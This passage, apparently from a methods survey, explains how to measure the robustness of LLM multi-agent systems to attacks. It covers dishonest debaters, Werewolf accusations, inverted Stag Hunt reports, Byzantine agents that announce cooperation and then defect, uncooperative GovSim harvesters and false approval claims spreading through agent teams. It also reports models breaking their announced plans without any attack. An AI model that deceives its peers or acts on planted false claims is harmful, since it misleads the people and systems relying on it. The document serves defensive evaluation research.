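Some agents never settle on an answer. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* pairs a team leader with a misleading advisor and sorts the outcomes into three groups: the leader rejects the wrong solution, accepts it, or reaches no decision. Counting "no decision" as resistance or deception would distort the result, because the leader hasn't accepted the wrong solution, but an attacker who only wants to block the work has still succeeded.

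### Changes in confidence

An agent's confidence can fall a long way before its answer changes. Abedini and colleagues describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people's opinions change in groups:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here b is an agent's belief in round t, and s is its starting belief. The weight γ measures how strongly the agent holds on to s, α measures how much it sticks to its current belief, and w measures how much each neighbour influences it.

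For example, an agent might start out 80% sure of the right answer to a question with two possible answers, while its neighbours stay at 20%. If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the agent's belief in the right answer falls to 56% after one round, 46% after two and 43% after three, then settles at 40%. The agent's answer changes in the second round, but its belief falls most in the first, when a test that records only answers would show no change.

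Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to the probabilities that the agents wrote down, though the agents don't calculate it themselves. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and task. When they fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 only, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10, but beliefs had usually settled before round 10, which made these rounds easier to predict. The fitted weights still help an evaluator distinguish an agent that keeps its first answer from one that gives its neighbours little weight.

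Confidence also separates mild errors from serious ones. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent gives a true answer, another argues for a false one, and a third judges. The paper's measure, the Confidence-Weighted Persuasion Override Rate, combines how often the judge picks the false answer with how confident it is in that answer. An attack that deceives a few judges thoroughly can get the same combined score as one that deceives many slightly, so the two parts are worth reporting separately as well.

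### Accusations in Werewolf

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to measure how single messages change beliefs. The researchers generated 200 seven-player games between LLM agents. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the 1,224 messages in which a player voiced suspicion of another ("she may be a wolf") or accused them outright ("she is a wolf"). Two of the researchers also labelled 150 of these messages, and the model's labels matched theirs on 144.

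The researchers then tested 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the place of a surviving villager and read everything that villager had seen before the message. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then read the message, along with its earlier ratings, and reported how far its belief about each player had moved, again from −3 to +3.

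The belief change is therefore the model's own report of a shift, not the difference between two separate ratings. Yang, Wu and colleagues chose this method so that the model would focus on the message instead of reassessing the whole game, but they acknowledge that seeing the earlier rating may anchor the new one. The question may also lead a model to report a shift when none occurred. An evaluator could test for this by asking the same question after a message that accuses nobody.

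After an outright accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 on average if the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser. The next table combines suspicions and accusations, and shows how their effect on suspicion of the accused depended on whether the model already trusted the accuser.

| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf | Accuser is a wolf, models of 30 billion parameters or more |
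|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (−3 or −2) | +0.94 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Neutral (−1 to +1) | +0.71 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| Distrusted (+2 or +3) | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

On average, the models moved towards an accusation even if they distrusted the accuser. This effect disappeared in models with at least 30 billion parameters. When a wolf they already distrusted accused someone, these models became slightly less suspicious of the accused and 0.47 more suspicious of the accuser. The study doesn't test what causes the pattern. Smaller models may react to the accusation without connecting it to their earlier view of the accuser, which would explain why larger models respond differently. Some accusations may contain good arguments, which are worth considering whoever makes them. The reported shifts might also partly reflect the way the question was asked.

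The study included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Given the trend with size, current frontier models may well be better at discounting a distrusted accuser, but confirming this would require a new test.

### Persuasion in debate

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early tests of a dishonest debater. Three agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, for three rounds in total. One agent has instructions to argue for a wrong answer throughout. The group's answer is the majority vote.

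They report that the adversary reduced the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) gives nearly the same range, 10–40%, and adds that agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. The range appeared in 2024, in tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models, so it is not an estimate for current systems.

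Part of that loss may come from the adversary's own vote rather than from persuasion. Suppose that three honest agents each have an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If an adversary that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, both remaining agents have to be right to win the vote, which happens 64% of the time. Accuracy drops by more than 25 percentage points, although neither honest agent has changed its answer. Real agents make similar mistakes, so the actual effect will differ, but an evaluator should always report the honest agents' accuracy separately from the group's.

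Amayuelas and colleagues also compare the first round with the last within attacked debates. This removes most of the problem, because the adversary casts a wrong vote in both. They combine the change in accuracy with the change in how often the other agents agree with the adversary. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: agreement with adversary | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: agreement with adversary |
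|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | +40.1 | −29.6 | +27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | +32.9 | −25.4 | +39.1 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −10.4 | −6.0 | −10.0 |

When accuracy falls and agreement with the adversary rises, as with GPT-3.5, the adversary is probably persuading the other agents. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU also fell, but so did its agreement with the adversary, which suggests some other cause. Debate can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones in response to other agents' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

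Extra rounds didn't help the groups recover in the 2024 tests, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Adding agents raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Abedini and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adding agents. Flip rates generally fell as the number of agents rose from four to eight. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish how much protection a larger group gives.

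Later work looks at which part of a message does the persuading. Hao and colleagues showed a model one message supporting a fixed wrong answer and varied what came with it:

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
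| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often the model adopted the wrong answer. The researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages are much higher than an evaluator should expect in ordinary debates. The differences within each column are more informative. Specific wrong reasoning was the most effective message for all three models, while generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. The messages also differ in length, so the quality of the reasoning may not fully explain these differences.

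Persuasive agents aren't necessarily accurate. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, agents that changed their verdict named the agent whose reasoning had persuaded them. Qwen-VL named Grok 324 times, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three agents and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. These reports are easy to collect and help trace influence, but an agent's account of why it changed its verdict may be wrong.

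### When a changed belief is reasonable

One can object that an agent that believes a false message may have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 30% of large orders already have finance's approval when they reach the checker. The planner mentions approval in 90% of those cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an order is approved, given that the message says so:

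$$P(\text{approved}\mid\text{message}) = \frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05}\approx 0.89$$

A checker that moves from 30% to 89% has updated correctly on the information it has. If it ignored the message, it would be wrong more often in ordinary use.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Hao and colleagues found that agents that started with a wrong answer and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer more often than agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The difference was 8 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. It is often a good policy for agents to listen to their peers, and attacks exploit their willingness to do so.

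But the objection applies only to the checker's belief. Being 89% sure does not allow the checker to skip the recorded approval. The evaluator should therefore score the belief and the action separately, because a checker with a reasonable belief can still act unreasonably.

A benchmark needs to judge the agent's belief using only what the agent could have known. The most exact option builds the calculation above into the environment. The evaluator decides how reliable each source is, tells the agents, and measures how far their stated probabilities are from those given by Bayes' rule. If the checker's instructions warn that half of all unapproved orders carry a false claim of approval, the correct probability falls from 89% to about 44%, so a checker that still reports 89% has ignored the warning.

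Warnings change the standard because they affect how much a persuasive message should count as evidence. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a philosophical commentary, discusses Ari Deller's argument that if models produce many persuasive but bad arguments, persuasiveness stops being a sign of good reasons. A warning that an attacker may be present gives an agent a similar reason to discount persuasive messages, which an unwarned agent lacks.

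In Werewolf, an evaluator could estimate the missing probabilities from the game logs by counting how often the players whom wolves accuse are wolves themselves. That frequency could then be the standard for a model that is confident the accuser is a wolf. The models respond almost equally to trusted villagers and trusted wolves (+0.94 and +0.96). This is not an error in itself, because a model that trusts both has no reason to treat their accusations differently, though it may have made a mistake in coming to trust the wolf.

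Evaluators often can't quantify a source's reliability, but they can still test whether the relative sizes of an agent's belief changes make sense. An agent should change its beliefs less for a source it has reason to distrust than for a reliable one, and adding text that contains no information about the question shouldn't make the change larger. GPT-4o failed the second test in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where generic text raised its adoption of the wrong answer by 13.4 percentage points compared with a bare claim.

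A reasonable response to bad information can still be a security failure for the system. Abedini and colleagues gave agents trust scores for their peers, based on ten warm-up questions, and told them to rely on the scores. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the flip rate from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly to earn a high score, the flip rate rose to 83%. The honest agents were following their instructions, and better reasoning about evidence might not have helped them much because the attacker's trust score was misleading. Updating the scores on a random 20% of later questions lowered the flip rate to 35%.

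## Measuring changes in cooperation

An agent that loses trust in the others may stop working with them, even on tasks that none of them can do alone. Researchers usually study this with games, because in a game each agent picks from a short list of actions and the payoffs determine which action counts as cooperating.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, every player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag is worth more, but the hunt succeeds only if enough players join it. A player can catch a hare alone. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, use these payoffs:

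| | Enough players choose Stag | Too few choose Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for choosing Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff for choosing Hare | 2 | 2 |

The Stag Hunt suits tests of unreliable messages because an agent's best choice depends on what the others will do, and messages are the main way to find out. An agent that expects enough others to join has no selfish reason to stay out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so an agent that defects after a false message might well have defected anyway.

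With these payoffs, an agent should choose Stag if it gives the hunt at least a 50% chance. Suppose that there are five agents and the hunt needs three. The agent then needs at least two of the other four to join. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-q)^4-4q(1-q)^3$$

This probability reaches 50% when q is about 0.39, so choosing Stag can make sense even if each of the others is more likely to choose Hare. If the hunt needs all five agents, q has to be at least 0.84. Whether a false report changes an agent's choice could therefore depend on how many agents the hunt needs.

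### Choice, report and outcome

In the experiments by Liu, Dalton and colleagues, groups of two to five agents play for up to four rounds. The experiments use seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and all the agents in a group run on the same model. The agents speak in a fixed order, and each states its action, its confidence and a one-sentence reason.

For some agents, the simulator inverts the action after the agent has chosen, changing Stag to Hare or Hare to Stag. A second call to the same model then writes a reason to match. The other agents see only the inverted version, and the simulator uses the inverted action to decide whether the hunt succeeds.

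The three things to record in a run like this are the model's original choice, the public report that the other agents read, and the executed outcome, which is whether the hunt succeeded. Here the executed action always matches the public report. In a real system they can differ, because an attacker on a message channel may be able to change the report of an agent's action but not the action itself.

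Now suppose that five agents need three for the hunt, and that all five choose Stag.

| Agents with inverted actions | Original Stag choices | Public Stag reports | Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20%) | 5 | 4 | Succeeds |
| 2 (40%) | 5 | 3 | Succeeds |
| 3 (60%) | 5 | 2 | Fails |
| 4 (80%) | 5 | 1 | Fails |

Success drops from 100% to zero between the second and third rows, even though no agent's behaviour has changed. Five copies of a program that always prints "Stag" would produce the same drop, which on a chart would look like a tipping point in the agents' trust.

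The real agents came fairly close to this pattern. With five agents and a threshold of three, the success rates were:

| | 20% of agents inverted | 80% of agents inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Success by original choices | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| Public success | 97.2% | 12.3% |

When 80% of the final actions (four of the five) are inverted, the inversion accounts for the whole gap between 77.8% and 12.3%. Even the remaining public successes are not a good sign, because three public Stag reports are then possible only if at least two of the inverted agents originally chose Hare.

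A success rate of 77.8% can still include a lot of individual defection, because a group can succeed with two members choosing Hare. The agents' behaviour may therefore have changed considerably. If five agents chose Stag independently, each would need to choose it about 85% of the time for the group to succeed 97% of the time, but only about 66% of the time for a success rate of 78%.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues report that the honest agents' Stag rate declined gradually as the share of inverted agents rose. They plot this rate without tabulating it, but it can be estimated from their payoff figures. When 80% of agents are inverted, each game has one honest agent. That agent would have earned an average of 3.03 per round if the simulator had executed everyone's original choices. Since Hare pays 2 and Stag pays at most 4, it must have chosen Stag at least 52% of the time. It actually earned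 an average of 1.44. The hunt succeeded in 12.3% of rounds, so Stag contributed at most 0.49 to that average, and the agent must have chosen Hare at least 48% of the time. If these figures cover the same rounds, the honest agent's Stag rate was about 52%.

The paper is right that inversion caused most of the fall in public success, but the honest agents also seem to have become much less cooperative. They were not cooperative enough to be safe, since an agent that always chose Hare would have earned 2 per round.

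The false reports probably contributed to this change. Honest agents were 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all the public reports were Stag than when none were. At 60% and 80% inversion, the public reports predicted honest agents' choices better than the hidden original choices did, but the reverse was true at 20% and 40%. These are correlations within games where all the agents share a history, and Liu, Dalton and colleagues don't claim that they show causation.

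### The missing conditions

The main setting has no clean runs to compare with. Only two-player games include runs without an inverted agent, and in groups of five at least 20% of agents are inverted. Success by the agents' original choices can't replace a clean run, because agents that speak later have already read inverted reports. Even if clean runs always succeeded, changes in the agents' choices could explain at most 22 points of the fall in success when 80% of agents are inverted, compared with 66 points for the inversion itself.

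The study also has no condition in which the simulator misreports the agents' choices but still executes the choices they made. In one variation, it picks the public action at random instead of inverting the agent's choice, but it still executes the action it reports. An agent that switches to Hare may therefore be reacting to false reports, failed hunts, or both. Inverted agents have another reason to change, because the public transcript is their only record of earlier rounds and an agent that chose Stag will presumably read that it chose Hare.

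Four conditions would separate these effects:

| Reports | Execution | What the comparison with the clean run measures |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | (This is the clean run) |
| Inverted | True | How agents respond to false reports |
| True | Inverted | How agents respond to hunts that fail unexpectedly |
| Inverted | Inverted | The combined effect |

All four conditions need the same models, group sizes, thresholds and speaking orders. The evaluator should also calculate the Stag rate from the same seats in each condition, because an agent's position affects what it has read. If the simulator inverts the second and fourth speakers, the evaluator should leave those speakers out of the clean run's rate too.

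In the second condition, if four agents appear to have chosen Hare but the hunt succeeds anyway, the honest agents can work out that the reports were false. The simplest way to prevent this is to play a single round. In longer games, the simulator could withhold the results until the end, including in the clean runs. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents can detect tampering would instead show them the results.

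### An agent that breaks its word

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tests a compromised agent that lies about its plans. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine component may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect anyone's score or commit anyone to anything.) Four players each broadcast one word and then choose Stag or Hare. If all four choose Stag, they get 10 points each. Otherwise, players who choose Stag get nothing. Players who choose Hare always get 3 points. The attacker is a script that broadcasts "stag" and then chooses Hare.

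Each condition has 20 games of five rounds. In the main tests the players are Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all fairly old models by now. This is how often the honest agents chose Stag:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One attacker | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two attackers | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
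| One attacker that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

All four players chose Stag in 77% of clean rounds and in none of the rounds with an attacker that always defects. Such an attacker makes a unanimous choice of Stag impossible whatever the honest agents do, so only their individual choices are informative. Over the last four of the five rounds, the honest agents chose Stag 38% of the time, compared with 87% in the clean runs. El Mir and colleagues write that about half of the honest agents go on cooperating after they detect the betrayal, but that figure averages all five rounds, including the first, before the attacker had betrayed anyone.

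The drop in cooperation can be a sensible response. In this game, Stag is worth choosing only if the chance that all the others will join is at least 30%. An agent that has watched the same player defect every time has no reason to think the chance is that high, and it does better with Hare. If a score counted all lost cooperation as damage, the most gullible agents would be rated the most robust.

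The payoffs support this reading. Honest agents earned 8.0 points per round without an attacker and 1.5 with one. Hare pays 3, so honest agents lose at least 5.0 points when an attacker always defects. The other 1.5 points of the loss come from honest agents that kept choosing Stag. Adding a second attacker reduced cooperation further but raised the honest agents' payoff slightly, to 1.7.

#### Two responses to betrayal

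El Mir and colleagues call a model "Defection-Prone" if, in more than half of its games, it chooses Hare in every round after the first betrayal, and "Cooperation-Persistent" otherwise. In the main tests, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to Hare in every game in which they were honest. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45.

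After being exploited for four rounds, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust, and chose Stag again. El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative might make them exploitable in this way, but they can't separate the effect of training from the effects of model size or other differences between the model families.

A model's type can change from one set of games to another. GPT-4o switched in all 27 four-player replication games, which makes it Defection-Prone, but in only 10 of 27 games with five or six players, which makes it Cooperation-Persistent. In 12 of the four-player games, it had already chosen Hare in the first round, so the attacker's betrayal can't have caused its defection. The cutoff at one half also separates similar rates. Qwen counted as persistent in one set of games after switching in 7 of 15, while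 Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as prone in another after switching in 8 of 14. Results are more informative when they give the switching rates, leave out agents that defected before the betrayal, and show how often agents make the same switch in clean runs.

#### Telling agents what they cannot see

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could read, this time without an attacker. In the ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In the star, the agents at the edge saw only the central agent's message. Only some groups received an explanation of these limits. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents chose Stag.

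| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know the limits | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents don't know the limits | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The paper attributes the collapse in cooperation to agents' reasoning about players they can't see, because groups that had lost the same messages without knowing it cooperated almost perfectly. This explanation may be right, but the prompts differed in other ways. The explicit prompt, which described the limits on what agents could see, also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent prompt omitted the number of players and the earlier actions of players whose messages the agent couldn't see. Even when all messages were visible, the silent prompt raised success from 70% to 100%, so the wording itself has an effect. A cleaner test would keep the player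 count, the history and the reasoning instructions the same, and change only the sentence that describes the limits.

For attacks that drop messages, agents in the clean and attacked runs must get the same description of the channels. If only the agents in the attacked runs are told that some messages may be missing, the warning alone could cause the drop in cooperation.

The star shows how the wrong baseline can mislead. In the explicit star, agents chose Stag only 24% of the time without an attacker. With an attacker present, honest agents chose Stag 13% of the time if the attacker was at the centre and 28% if it was at the edge. If the attacked groups had the same explicit prompt, as seems likely, the attacker at the centre reduced cooperation by 11 points and the one at the edge didn't reduce it at all. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star makes the attack worse, but they compare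 these rates with 50% for an attacked group in which everyone sees all messages, rather than with the star without an attacker.

#### Models that break their word without an attack

Models also break their word when there is no attacker. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action in six games. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and 15.3% of the time in one where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%. An honest agent that breaks its word during an attack may therefore have done so without the attack.

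Breaking an announcement isn't always uncooperative. In the restaurant game, everyone is better off if they all order cheap meals, but each diner gains by ordering an expensive one. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in that game, slightly more than GPT-5.2, but it did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 per round, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2's groups.

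### How long a shared resource lasts

Cooperation can also mean restraint in using a shared resource. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) in which agents discuss and then harvest a common resource, such as the fish in a lake. A run lasts 12 simulated months or until the resource is gone. Three of the four agents behave normally, while the fourth follows a plan for one of six uncooperative behaviours, such as deception, threats, open greed or panic buying. Another model revises the plan after every turn.

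The main measure is survival time, the number of months the resource lasts.

| Model | All agents cooperative | One uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mistral-7B appears unaffected by attacks only because its groups empty the lake in the first month even without one. Runs stop at month 12, so for groups that get that far, we don't know how much longer the resource would have lasted. Failures without an attack are common in this environment. In the original 2024 tests, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

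An uncooperative agent can also empty the lake without influencing anyone. Take a simplified lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and in which whatever is left doubles every month up to that limit. Four agents that take 10 tonnes each leave 60, and the lake refills completely. Now one of them starts taking 25, while the other three carry on as before:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
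|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Survival time falls from at least 12 months to 4, even though the honest agents have not changed their behaviour. As with the inverted hunters, the evaluator can calculate this result before running any attack, by combining the honest agents' catches from the clean run with the attacker's planned catches. Differences between the calculated and actual results show how the honest agents responded. If they retaliate by taking 15 tonnes each, the lake is empty in month 2. If they cut back to 8 tonnes each, it lasts indefinitely, but the attacker takes three times as much as anyone else. If the attacker makes threats, the lake surviving the full 12 months could mean that the others gave in.

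Kulshreshtha and colleagues also report overuse, the share of catches above a sustainable limit. This measure includes the uncooperative agent's own catches, which make up a quarter of the total if all four agents fish every month. That agent alone could therefore account for the 17.4% overuse with GPT-5-mini, but some honest agents must also have exceeded the limit to produce the 34.4% with GPT-4.1-mini. They may have done so without changing their behaviour, because the sustainability threshold in GovSim changes over time (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). In the simplified lake, an equal share of the sustainable catch is 12.5 tonnes in month 1 and 8.75 in month 3, so an agent that takes 10 tonnes every month counts as overusing by month 3. Comparing the honest agents' catches in tonnes avoids this problem.

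The paper combines survival, gain, equality and overuse into a "system health" score from 0 to 100, but the published scores don't seem to follow from the formula. For GPT-5-mini with an uncooperative agent, the five components average about 56, but the table lists 23.2. The separate components are therefore safer to use than the combined score.

Only some of the six behaviours are communication attacks. Open greed, for example, misleads no one, because the agent announces that it will take as much as it can and then does so. It was among the behaviours that emptied the lake fastest, while deception let the lake survive longer, so survival time seems to depend more on how much the agent takes than on what it says. To measure the effect of the messages, an evaluator could give the uncooperative agent the same catches in every run and make its announcements honest in some runs and false in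 others. Any difference in the other agents' catches would then be due to the lies.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it captures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' cooperation rate | Their choices | Sensible withdrawal from a hopeless hunt, and any decline that occurs in clean runs |
| Honest agents' payoff | What the attack cost them | The attacker's own action, and the rules of the game |
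| Survival time | Whether the group preserves a resource | The attacker's own harvest, the 12-month limit, and honest agents' submission to threats |
| Return to cooperation | Recovery after a betrayal | Whether the attack has stopped, and whether the agent ever stopped cooperating |

Average payoff sometimes gives no information beyond the cooperation rate. When El Mir and colleagues' attacker always defects, an honest agent gets 3 points for Hare and nothing for Stag, so its average payoff is three times the rate at which it chooses Hare. The cooperation rate no longer determines the payoff when the hunt can still succeed, such as when the attacker defects only half the time.

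Cooperation rates are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on the goals agents are given. Liu, Dalton and colleagues tell agents to help the group reach the best outcome and to consider whether they trust the others' reports, while El Mir and colleagues tell them that their sole objective is to maximise their own score. Payoffs matter too, at least for people. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), participants could announce their intended actions in a repeated game. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. A finding may therefore reverse under different payoffs, so it's worth testing at least two sets.

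Return to cooperation needs more care than the other measures because a test based only on the last round will count an agent as recovered even if it never stopped choosing Stag. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study of people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which actions sometimes weren't carried out as intended, makes a similar distinction. It calls players lenient if they don't retaliate after a first defection, and forgiving if they punish it but then try to cooperate again. For LLM agents, this suggests reporting how many stopped cooperating after the betrayal and, of those, how many resumed.

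Measuring recovery also requires the attacker to stop. If it keeps defecting in a hunt that needs everyone, an agent that goes back to Stag hasn't usefully recovered, because the hunt still fails. After the attacker stops, no agent gains by returning to Stag alone, so agents that are willing to cooperate may still wait for each other. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem, since the first agent to return to cooperation lowers its own payoff while the others defect.

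One way round this is to give the agents a fixed history. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tell two agents how the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma ended, let each decide whether to apologise, show them both decisions, and then ask for their next move. Every agent faces the same betrayal, so differences in the next move aren't due to differences in earlier play. Apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other agent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. After one agent had defected against the other, apologies that came with compensation led to mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral. Conciliatory messages are therefore not evidence that cooperation has recovered unless the agents' actions match them.

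Some researchers combine the decline and the recovery in one score. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's results over time with an undisturbed baseline, so that a score of 1 means the disruption made no difference. The baseline can be the group's own runs without a disruption or a standard shared by all groups. The paper uses a shared standard because it compares people with GPT-4 agents, and the two behave differently even without a disruption.

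The choice of baseline can change how groups rank. Suppose one group cooperates 90% of the time in clean runs and 60% under attack, while another cooperates 50% of the time in both. Dividing each group's cooperation under attack by its own clean-run rate gives 0.67 for the first group and 1 for the second. Dividing by a shared baseline of 70% gives 0.86 and 0.71. The group's own baseline is right for measuring what the attack changed, and a shared baseline is better for choosing which group to rely on during an attack.

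## Measuring how far a change spreads and how long it lasts

Suppose the checker in the purchase example accepts the false claim of approval. The damage may stop there, or the buyer may repeat the claim to an accounting agent, which then pays the invoice without looking for the approval. If one of the agents saves the claim in shared notes, it may affect next month's orders too. To measure this spread, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as an affected agent.

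### Repeating, believing and acting

An agent can repeat a false claim without treating it as true. For example, the checker might write that the planner reports an approval from finance but that no record of it exists. A search for the words of the claim would count the checker as affected, even though it correctly flagged the claim as unsupported. The search would also miss the buyer if it placed an order because of the claim but never mentioned it.

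In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study how small errors spread through six multi-agent frameworks. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. When they track a planted claim, they exclude any output that mentions it only to reject it.

The evaluator can test whether the second half of this definition is met by replaying the buyer's step several times with the claim deleted from its context. If the buyer places the order just as often, it probably wasn't relying on the claim.

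Adoption still combines believing a claim with acting on it, so three separate records are worth keeping for each agent. The trace shows whether the agent repeated the claim, privately questioning a copy of the agent shows whether it believes the claim, and comparing its behaviour with clean runs shows whether it acted differently.

A study of robot teams shows how much the choice of record matters. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, test teams in which language models plan the robots' actions. The attacker wants a false claim to lead to an unsafe action, such as crossing a patrol boundary or approving an invalid handoff. The study covers three architectures, and its headline figure for each measures something different:

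| Architecture | Headline result |
|---|---|
| The robots talk directly to each other | The robot that first hears the claim endorses it at a rate of up to 96.7%, and activation follows endorsement at a rate of up to 100% |
| A central planner proposes a plan, then the robots discuss it | Unsafe actions succeed at a rate of up to 97.8% |
| A central planner revises the plan using the robots' feedback | The attack triggers up to 88.3% of the unsafe actions defined for the tasks |

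It would be tempting to conclude that the third architecture is the safest, but these figures can't support a ranking.

### Five measures

Once "affected" has a definition, five measures describe the spread and duration of a change:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share of agents affected | The fraction of honest agents that repeat, believe or act on the false content, either in a given round or at any point in the run |
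| Message steps reached | The largest number of messages that carried the content from where it entered to an affected agent |
| Time to first changed action | The first round in which an honest agent does something that the evaluator defined beforehand as a change |
| Persistence | The share of agents still affected a given time after the source is gone |
| Recovery | Of the agents affected when the source disappeared, the share that go back to behaving as in clean runs |

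For example, suppose the purchasing team has four honest agents after the planner. An attacker alters the planner's messages in rounds 1 to 3. The evaluator then stops the attack and deletes the altered messages from every agent's context. "Acts" means an agent skips a step because of the false approval, and a dash means it behaves as in the clean run.

| Agent | Message steps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
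|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 1 | Acts | Acts | Acts | – | – | – |
| Buyer | 2 | – | Repeats | Acts | Acts | – | – |
| Accountant | 3 | – | – | Repeats | Repeats | Acts | Acts |
| Stock clerk | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | Repeats |

The claim travelled four steps, but it changed agents' actions only up to the third step. Three of the four agents acted on it at some point, though never more than two in the same round. The first changed action came in round 1.

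Recovery is perfect because the only two agents acting on the claim when the attack stops, the checker and the buyer, are back to normal by round 5. But the accountant picks up the claim from the buyer, so a quarter of the team is acting on it in round 6, the same share as in round 1. An evaluator who followed only the agents affected in round 3 would miss the accountant and report that the system had recovered.

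### Spread as contagion

Xie and colleagues fit a model of contagion to such data. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, then

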